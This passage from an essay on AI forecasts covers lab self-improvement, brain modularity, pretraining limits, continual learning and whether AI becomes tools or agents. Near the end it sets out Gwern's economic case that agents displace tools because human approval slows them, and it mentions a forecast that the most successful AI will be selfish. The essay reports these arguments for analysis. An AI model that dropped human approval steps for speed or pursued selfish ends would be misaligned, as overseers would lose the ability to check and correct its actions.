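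A month later, Google DeepMind's account sounded different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) adds that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab did not disclose how much compute the agents control, and Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

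The two accounts may be compatible, because AI can contribute to most of the work without changing the rate of progress, especially if experiments take most of the time. The October report is better evidence about speed, since it drew on the lab's own measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. Neither shows how often an AI system came up with the central idea for a new learning algorithm.

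AI systems that do engineering can reasonably be counted as a third route. Clune suggested something similar when he wrote that general AI from either approach could speed up research on the other, but he was describing what would happen after general AI existed. Today's AI systems began doing engineering before that point, and they came mostly from the manual approach. They could still carry out his programme by designing architectures, learning rules and training environments with less and less human help.

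Byrnes's comparison of the genome to source code also still holds, with AI systems taking over some of the engineers' work. But he predicted that an AGI's learning algorithm would be "directly invented, understood, and programmed by humans", and these three jobs can now be divided between people and AI. AI already does much of the programming. People still seem to supply most of the central ideas, although DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve are exceptions. Understanding may be the hardest job for people to keep, because a lab can produce code faster than its staff can read it, even when the code is perfectly readable.

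## Built-in modules or one general learner: forecasts from how brains are organised

Byrnes and Clune disagreed about who would design the learning algorithm. A related question is how much an AI system should contain before it learns anything. People who studied the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, drew opposite conclusions about this.

### Two readings of the cortex

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, compared the two views in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had popularised the older view, evolved modularity, since about 1990. They saw the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", such as one for recognising faces and another for choosing a mate. In their view, genes supply most of each program and learning mainly adjusts it. Cannell thinks genes supply a general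 learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience produces nearly everything else.

Each view suggests a route to general AI. If the mind is a collection of inborn programs, engineers may have to work out and build many separate mechanisms. HMAX, a vision program from the late 1990s, took this approach, with a preset hierarchy of feature detectors and little learning. If the cortex is a general learner, engineers can write a simple learning procedure and put their effort into data and computing power. Cannell predicted that the second route would succeed. He thought general AI could arrive around the time developers could train networks with roughly as many neurons and connections as a brain, which might be "surprisingly close".

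Cosmides and Tooby were explaining human behaviour, so the rival AI forecast is mostly Cannell's inference from their theory. Cannell accepted that the adult brain has specialised parts but disagreed about their origin, arguing that a region's function comes from the data that reaches it.

### What rewired brains can show

His best evidence was an experiment from 2000 in which researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the region that normally handles sound. The region developed the kind of feature detectors found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mainly in visual cortex. This is hard to explain if evolution wired each region for one task.

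A commenter on the essay listed evidence for built-in modules. The same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces, sometimes permanently. Many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born.

Cannell replied that damaging a region also destroys whatever it has learned, so face blindness fits both theories. The regular layout is also weak evidence for built-in modules, because nerves from the eyes reach the same place in almost everyone. What newborn animals can do is harder for his view to explain, since a general learner with no experience should be able to do very little. But he called the evidence for his view decisive only for the cortex, and newborns may rely largely on other parts of the brain.

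The ferret experiment doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank, either. Visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, so the same inborn circuit might process both sight and sound.

### A gigabyte of wiring instructions

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour is not learned. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dig. Image-recognition systems, by contrast, were learning from about 10 million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for months to get as many. Unlike Zador, many AI researchers explained this difference by concluding that animals must have a powerful way of learning without labels.

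Inborn behaviour has to come from the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth two bits:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about three quarters of a gigabyte

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

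10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list would be about 600,000 times too big to fit in the genome, even if the genome described nothing but the brain. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table showing which ones connect has 302², or about 91,000, entries. That table would easily fit in the worm's genome, which can hold about 200 million bits.

The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain compact wiring rules. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps, because rules short enough to fit are likely to be general.

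Cannell had used the same limit to argue for learning, since a small genome has little room for ready-made mental programs. The limit rules out a full list of connections, but it doesn't settle the question. Three quarters of a gigabyte is still a lot of room for rules, given that a programmer can define a transformer in a few hundred lines of code.

Zador doubted that scaling up the networks of 2019 would produce even the intelligence of a mouse. He expected AI to need better starting structure, including wiring patterns borrowed from the cortex and compact solutions carried over from earlier tasks. He thought only a machine built much like a brain could match the particular set of abilities that people call general intelligence.

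### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

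The team trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the large network's weights. They restarted the large network's training from the reproduced weights and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

A genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits, a 322-fold compression. The larger network classified 94% of digits correctly before further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. On a harder set of colour photographs, with 92-fold compression, initial accuracy was 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

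Zador had hoped the bottleneck would produce networks that learn quickly. But on the photographs, the compressed network's only advantage was a higher starting score. It then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score.

Results on new tasks were mixed. Starting from the digit network made learning to recognise clothes slightly slower than starting from random weights. When moving from photographs to house numbers, the method worked as well as copying every weight, but needed to pass on 92 times fewer values. A simulated cheetah trained this way ran normally, whereas ordinary training often taught it to tumble or slide on its back. It also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

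The method seems good at compressing a solution and sometimes at removing its quirks, but the large network still has to be trained to find that solution.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) later used the same idea to connect modules. They built a network from copies of one module and gave it memory puzzles about binary strings. With 80 neurons in each module, every link between two modules has 80 × 80, or 6,400, weights. Training these weights directly adds another 6,400 for each new module, whereas a generator network that produces them stayed nearly the same size as the puzzles got harder. The networks with generated links were also less affected by random changes to their weights when the modules were small.

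*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact code had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because only 65 random networks were competent and their weights followed a different distribution. All these networks are also far smaller than a language model.

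### Modules that evolve when connections cost something

In simulations, rewarding performance is usually not enough to make specialised parts evolve, even though they can be useful. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested another explanation for modules, that they are a by-product of saving on wiring. Biological connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals.

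Researchers evolved small networks, with at most 14 units between input and output, to look at eight pixels and report whether the left four and the right four both contained a target pattern. In 50 runs, only correct answers helped a network reproduce. In another 50, shorter total wiring also helped, though the program counted it only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

The team measured modularity with a standard score, Q:

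Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance

| Result | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when the question became "either side?" | 65 | 3 |

Many tangled networks also solved the task perfectly, so selection for correct answers alone created no pressure for them to change. Of the perfect networks, those with the lowest penalty for connections were modular. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them was not enough to produce modules. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that the same penalty also produced networks whose modules were arranged in a hierarchy.

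The task divides in two, which favours modules. But the penalty also increased modularity, by a smaller amount, on a task that could not be divided.

### Connection costs in AI hardware

So forecasters can check whether connections use extra resources in the hardware that runs AI. Inside a chip, they mostly don't. A standard transformer layer multiplies its input by a complete table of weights, and a weight of zero usually takes as much work as any other, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove connections.

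Links between machines do impose a wiring constraint. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a cluster in which chips in the same machine exchange about 160 gigabytes a second in practice, while a link between machines carries about 40. DeepSeek's engineers therefore divided 256 parts of the model into eight groups, one per machine, and limited how many machines each token could use. But the engineers drew these boundaries themselves, and nothing in the arrangement rewards a group for specialising in a subject.

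Researchers at OpenAI deliberately imposed a similar constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. The set of connections needed for a given task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. This resembles the result of Clune and colleagues, but the sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the method still takes much more computing power than ordinary training, and that the models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

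Brains may have become modular because having fewer connections saves energy. On today's chips, however, a sparse network can use more energy than a dense one, so anyone who expected AI to become modular for the same reason should have expected it to happen slowly, if at all. New hardware could change that.

### Large general networks won

Cannell was right about how the leading systems would be trained. They are large networks that learn from huge amounts of data, and their designers don't build in separate faculties for grammar or arithmetic. Deep learning already led in vision and speech in 2015, so his forecast partly followed an existing trend, but extending it to general intelligence was bold.

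His comparison with the brain was less accurate. He expected successful designs to be very similar to the brain, but the transformer has since displaced the recurrent networks with added memory that he gave as examples of simple general learners. The number of connections was also only a rough guide to what a network could do. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, about 1% of the brain's 100 trillion connections, and many of today's language models can do things he thought would require a network closer to the brain's size.

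Zador's forecast did worse, although he may well be right about animals. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Scaled-up transformers have since passed that standard. Progress has been slower on physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, which he thought should come first. He was right that new tasks would build on solutions to old ones, but developers do this by reusing all of a trained model's weights, without a genomic bottleneck.

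Zador's point that animals need little data still stands. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a person would need at least 5,000 years to read a modern language model's training text. People must therefore start with something that these models lack. Zador wrongly assumed that engineers would have to build it in, when they could use more data instead.

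### Whether experts are modules

Some division of labour has returned within these large networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this design the dominant choice for scaling language models and say that developers adopt it mainly for efficiency.

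Salatiello counts experts and the agents in multi-agent systems as modules, and sees a broad move toward modular designs. But the classification also includes single units and whole layers as "implicit" modules. By that standard every neural network is modular, so a forecast that AI will be modular would almost certainly come true.

Salatiello more usefully describes a typical modular system as one whose parts are specialised, exchange little information, and can mostly work without each other. Experts meet these conditions only partly.

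Researchers disagree about how specialised experts are. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the most-used experts for nine subject areas, including law, mathematics and biology, in three models. For a typical pair of subjects, about 87% of the experts on either list were on both. They concluded that a "standing committee" of experts handles most of the processing in every subject. However, they mainly measured routing at the last token of multiple-choice questions, which may look much the same whatever the subject, so the true overlap could be lower.

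Herbst and colleagues find that experts do specialise, but in narrow operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different kinds shared 15–24%. The neurons for one subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts served other subjects too. This helps explain the disagreement, because a model can have specialised neurons even when the boundaries between its experts don't match the boundaries between subjects.

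Experts also depend heavily on each other. In *EMO*, when Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to a subject, its score fell by about 10 percentage points. They then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Keeping only a quarter of this model's experts lowered its score by about one point, and the complete model scored nearly as well as the standard one. As in the simulation by Clune and colleagues, useful modules appeared when something besides performance favoured them.

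Even these modules don't fit the evolved-modularity view, because the developers built in no knowledge of mathematics or biology. The experts learned their roles from data, much as Cannell thought regions of the cortex do.

Agents in a multi-agent system are more independent than experts, since each can work alone and they usually communicate in short messages. But the "programmer" and "reviewer" agents are often the same model with different instructions, so they are more like two people with similar brains and different jobs than two regions of one brain.

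## Forecasts from animals that training on text would give way

Today's language models, modular or not, get most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, forecast in December 2024 that this kind of pretraining would end. In 2025 Richard Sutton went further and argued that language models were the wrong foundation for intelligence. Both used comparisons with animals to support their views. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, used the example of a newborn zebra to defend pretraining.

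Sutskever was speaking at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where he accepted an award for a 2014 paper, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). His main argument was that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet" (quoted from the transcript *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI. He said the existing text would still take developers quite far, and he gave no date for when training on it would end.

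The supply of text could matter because people don't write fast enough to keep up with the growth in training. The usual rule is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion as compute grows. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so the text has to grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the text has to double every year. A lab that started with the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama-3 would need about 500 trillion five years later.

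### A steeper line for human ancestors

Sutskever then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in mammals. Both axes were logarithmic, so equal steps along an axis multiply the mass by equal amounts. Biologists have long described the relationship with a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope b:

log(brain mass) = log(a) + b × log(body mass)

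If b is below 1, heavier animals have relatively smaller brains. On Sutskever's graph, non-human primates fell along much the same line as other mammals, but the hominids (here, humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals) followed a line with a different slope. He took this as a precedent for "some kind of different scaling". In his view, pretraining was only the first thing AI developers had learned to scale, so they could find another.

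*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) gives recent estimates of the slopes, using the volume of the braincase:

| Group | Species | Slope | Brain size when body mass doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living primates except humans | 224 | 0.80 | 1.7× |
| All fossil hominids | 16 | 1.19 | 2.3× |
| Genus *Homo* only | 7 | 1.27 | 2.4× |

A steeper line for hominids means that their advantage in brain size over other primates grows with body size, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. If hominids instead had brains three times as large as other primates' at every body size, their line would be higher but parallel, like a method that reduces compute by a constant factor. An advantage that grows with size would be a far more valuable discovery for an AI lab.

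### Seven species and a curve

The hominid slope is estimated from only seven *Homo* species. Taken alone, they give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8, which includes the 0.8 of other primates. Leaving out the Neanderthals would raise the estimate to about 1.5. The paper's test finds a clear difference between the slopes, but it pools the seven species with more than 200 living ones, which assumes that fossil averages are no noisier than measurements of living animals. For *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, there is only one braincase. Hawks, in *Brain body allometry revisited across mammals*, makes a similar complaint about an earlier dataset, in which the apparent hominid pattern probably came from the choice of species and averages.

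The species also lived at different times, from nearly two million years ago to the recent past. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Nicholson, Baker and colleagues, 2024) attributes the growth of hominid brains to change within species. If brains and bodies both grew over time for separate reasons, a graph of the averages could show a steep line even if no rule connected the two. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the small-brained *Homo naledi* and the large-brained *Homo heidelbergensis* lived at about the same time and both lie fairly close to the line.

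A curve may describe the relationship between brain and body size better than straight lines do. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) analysed 1,504 mammals and found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic axes. Brain size rises about 44% less steeply with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. One curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals, so many apparent differences in slope between orders were due to body size. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* notes the same curvature in birds.

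The curve doesn't explain why the hominid line is steeper. It flattens as bodies get heavier, so it predicts a shallower line for hominids than for small monkeys. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size changed on the branch leading to humans at 23 times the background rate for mammals. Sutskever was right that something unusual happened, but the evidence for rapid change is much stronger than the evidence for a new scaling rule.

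Herculano-Houzel (2009) reached yet another conclusion in *The Human Brain in Numbers* by counting neurons. She dissolved brain tissue into a suspension and counted the cell nuclei. A human brain had about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Its mass was also within 10% of what human body size predicts, based on the primates in her sample. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, because their bodies are too large for their brains.

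She did find a difference in scaling, but it was between rodents and primates. According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. Primates can therefore fit far more neurons into a brain of a given size. Primates in general share this advantage, so it can't be what set hominids apart. Humans have the most neurons of any primate, about 86 billion, because they have the largest primate brain. Someone starting from this finding in 2024 could have concluded that developers should keep enlarging the same kind of model, which is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's forecast.

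Even a proven change of slope would be a rough guide to AI. Scaling laws predict performance from the resources developers put into training, but body mass does not measure the resources that go into evolving a brain. Brain mass is also a poor measure of ability, since an elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as a person's.

The graph also doesn't identify a method, though Sutskever had once suggested one. *An observation on self-play* describes a 2017 talk in which he showed a similar picture of hominid brains and offered an explanation: once the main threat to a hominid was other hominids, slightly cleverer individuals kept gaining an advantage. The equivalent in AI is self-play, in which programs improve by competing with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced superhuman game players but nothing as general as a language model. By 2024 he was presenting the graph without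 the explanation, which made the forecast much vaguer.

### Squirrels and zebras

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected to how language models learn rather than to the supply of text. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argued that an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, while a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation and can't find out from ordinary conversation whether its own answer was right. Reinforcement learning has a standard of right and wrong because some actions bring more reward than others.

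He argued that animals never receive examples of the correct action. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone to copy, and "squirrels don't go to school". He thought that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of his 2019 lesson about methods that depend on human knowledge.

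Patel gave the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. They disagreed more deeply about which animal to study. Patel wanted to know what lets people build semiconductors when squirrels don't, while Sutton cared most about what people and squirrels share.

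They also disagreed about whether predicting the next word counts as learning about the world. Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction, but he regards the next token as an action the model should take, not as the world's response to an action. His description fits a model in use, which produces the tokens itself. During pretraining, the text comes from outside regardless of what the model does, so the model's position is closer to watching. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had used the absence of labels in animal learning to argue for unsupervised methods, which include text pretraining, but ten years later Sutton used it to argue against text pretraining.

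In a written reply in October 2025, Karpathy conceded that this kind of supervised learning hardly exists among animals, but noted that a zebra can run within minutes of birth. Random twitching could not teach it that quickly, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. AI developers are not going to repeat evolution, but they have the internet to train on. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote, in the text that MarketNews reproduces. In his view, it gives a network a reasonable starting point for reinforcement learning.

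Reinforcement learning on text needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Suppose an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 50,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁷, attempts, and until then it would have no reward to learn from. If pretraining raises its success rate to even 1%, it gets a reward about once every hundred attempts. In games, one of two random players usually wins, so even untrained players get rewards to learn from. This helps explain why reinforcement learning worked from scratch for Go long before anyone could use it on written mathematics.

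The zebra and squirrel examples are compatible. The forecasts differ because Sutton compares training an AI with one animal's lifetime, in which nobody supplies correct answers, whereas Karpathy compares it with a lifetime plus all the evolution before it. Biological evidence can't show which comparison suits a machine. Karpathy's is also inexact, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while a trillion weights, even at one byte each, take up more than a thousand times as much. Evolution can pass on wiring rules and instincts, but not the knowledge of chemistry, case law and the plots of novels that a model gets from pretraining.

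### Pretraining paused, then improved faster

Sutskever's forecast looked accurate in 2025. OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months, the company's gains came from training after pretraining.

Then pretraining recovered. OpenAI's loss fell faster from February 2026, which led Raschka (2026) to conclude that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A curve that Kaplan published in December shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has kept falling too.

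The sudden improvement may have come from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The fix would have let OpenAI apply two years of research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the earlier slowdown came from an engineering failure at one company, not a shortage of text.

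Nobody outside the labs can tell how much larger the new training runs are. Loss falls when a developer uses a bigger model, more text, better text or a better method, and the companies don't publish how much each contributed. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, so the figures show little about how well the models predict other kinds of writing.

Better text may have mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Sutskever had said that data was not growing, but its quality was improving quickly.

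However, the experiment doesn't refute him. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. A developer can pick the best 6 billion from the trillions of tokens available. For a frontier run, which needs thousands of times more text, the developer can't be nearly as selective, so some of the 12-fold gain would probably disappear at the scale where a shortage would matter.

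Whether pretraining "as we know it" has ended depends on what "as we know it" means. Labs have not stopped pretraining, and it again contributes large gains. If the phrase meant relying on ever more text from the web, Sutskever may well be right, but no one can check unless the labs disclose what they train on.

### More computation for each answer

He suggested that agents, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and more computation at answer time might come next. The last has been the most successful since the talk, together with the reinforcement learning that makes it useful.

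An ordinary language model does a nearly fixed amount of work for each token, so it can work harder on a difficult problem only by producing more tokens. Developers train reasoning models to use those extra tokens well:

1. The pretrained model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests.
2. It writes many attempts, each with its intermediate steps.
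3. The program rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the steps in those attempts more likely.

After many rounds, the model often checks its own work and starts again when an approach fails. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer uses about 100 times as much computation as one that writes 100 tokens.

Repeated attempts show why this can help so much. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

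1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 5%, then the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. The model still has to pick out the correct attempt. This is easy for code with good tests but hard for a business plan, which is one reason progress has been uneven.

Reinforcement learning also requires labs to choose which tasks to train on, whereas in pretraining they could train on everything. In the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. He thought one possible cause was that labs now have to make this choice. A model can become excellent at the chosen tasks and remain strangely weak at similar ones.

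### How much each argument predicted

Sutskever's forecasts would be the same without the brain graph in his talk. The graph supported only the claim that another kind of scaling was possible, and he acknowledged that his three candidates came from what other researchers were already trying. When asked about further ideas from biology, he said that the inspiration so far amounted to "let's use neurons" and that more detailed borrowing had been hard to find.

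Sutskever's looser comparisons had sometimes helped him. In 2014 he reasoned that neurons are slow, so anything a person can do in a fraction of a second must take only a few steps, and a ten-layer network should be able to do it too. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that this treats an artificial neuron as computationally equal to a biological one, which is very doubtful. The argument still encouraged him to train large networks, which was the right decision.

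The argument about data contributed more, because it gave a reason to expect that gains would have to come from something other than more text, and for more than a year most of OpenAI's did. It was right about the direction but partly wrong about the reason, since a shortage of text was probably not what held pretraining back in 2025. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was on hold while labs collected the easier gains from reasoning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which quotes him, adds that reasoning had for a time offered similar improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

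Sutskever's forecast probably rested mostly on recent results. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, three months before the talk. By then he had also told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, as *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* recounts. He was extending a trend that was a few months old, which is a reasonable way to forecast but doesn't require a comparison with hominids.

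### Learning after training ends

The growth of reinforcement learning can't settle the dispute between Sutton and Karpathy, because both expected it. As Patel pointed out in the interview, people who favour language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience. They disagree with Sutton about whether that learning should start from a model trained on text. By December 2026 the leading general-purpose models all started that way. This fits Karpathy's account, although he was describing what labs already did. Sutton set no deadline, so his forecast could still come true.

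He has a stronger case on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. Every mammal has this ability, but leading language models have weights that stay fixed after release, so they can carry lessons forward only through the notes that agents keep.

Updating the weights during use is difficult because one weight contributes to many skills. A training step changes each weight w by

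change in w = −α × g

where g is the direction that increases the error on the new example and α is the step size. The calculation takes no account of older skills that depend on the same weight, so a model that learns a new task can lose an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining largely avoids it by mixing all subjects together, but an agent meets its experiences in order.

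Sutton's proposed design, OaK, would learn a separate step size for each weight, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Weights that hold settled knowledge could then change very little while others changed quickly. Every part of the system would keep learning, and the system would continually form new abstractions from its experience.

Forecasts of when the problem will be solved vary widely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* collects several from 2025. Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would last beyond the next few years, and Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Karpathy, in a separate interview with Patel, expected the remaining weaknesses of AI agents, including this one, to take about a decade to fix. He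 based that figure on intuition and about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

Douglas's forecast, like the bet on transformers, needed its terms defined. With less than a month of 2026 left, it has failed if it meant models that safely update their own weights in everyday use, but he could claim success if notes, longer inputs and frequent new releases count as satisfying.

New companies are working on the problem. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million for smaller models that adapt as they go (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. He considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas instead of more adjustments (The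 Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. A single data-centre graphics chip can draw 700 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders reject synthetic data as "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton now credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence, and says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units to keep a network able to learn. It is less obvious that resetting units would also protect what the network already knows.

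The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* calls the lab's goal contrarian. The launch is better evidence that Sutton believes in his approach than that he is right. A fair test would be whether an agent that starts without human text can overtake a pretrained model at a job both can attempt, such as running a household robot for a year. If Oak Lab's agents turn out to need pretraining first, Karpathy's zebra example will have been the better basis for a forecast.

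## Tools, services or agents: forecasts from competition as selection

Sutton and Karpathy disagreed about how an AI system should learn. Other forecasters treat competition among products as a form of natural selection and ask which kind of finished system will sell. One forecast was that programs that act would displace programs that only give advice, and another was that AI would grow into a large collection of limited services. A third, based more explicitly on evolution, is that the most successful AI systems will be selfish.

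### Why advice turns into action

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool, since it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky expected general AI to be a tool by default and thought tools would be much safer than agents.

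Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 with later revisions, predicted that tools would lose. Part of the argument is economic. A person who has to approve each step limits the speed of the whole process, a case of Amdahl's law:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time taken by the part that stays the same

If a program spends nine minutes preparing a decision and a person spends one minute approving it, removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the program becomes ten times faster, the process takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person saves 53%. As the program gets faster, its owner saves a larger share of the time by letting it act alone.

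People may also stop adding much to what a program can do alone. In "advanced chess", a person plays with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argued that acting makes a program more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled as above or below it. If the numbers are random, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it needs only ten, because each answer halves the range. Programs can gain in similar ways by choosing which part of an input to examine or how long to work on it. AlphaGo learned first from human games but became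 superhuman by playing against itself.

Finally, an agent can always answer without doing anything else, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern also counts attention as an action, because the network selects which parts of its input to focus on, so even a transformer that only translates is partly an agent. A definition this broad makes the claim about intelligence almost impossible to disprove. The economic claim is easier to check. Gwern allowed that laws or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected pressure to adopt them to continue.

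### General intelligence as a set of services

At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from how researchers produce AI. Drexler's talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) gives the reasoning in short steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
2. AI will gradually automate the tasks that people perform.
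3. Research and development consists of such tasks, so AI will automate it too.
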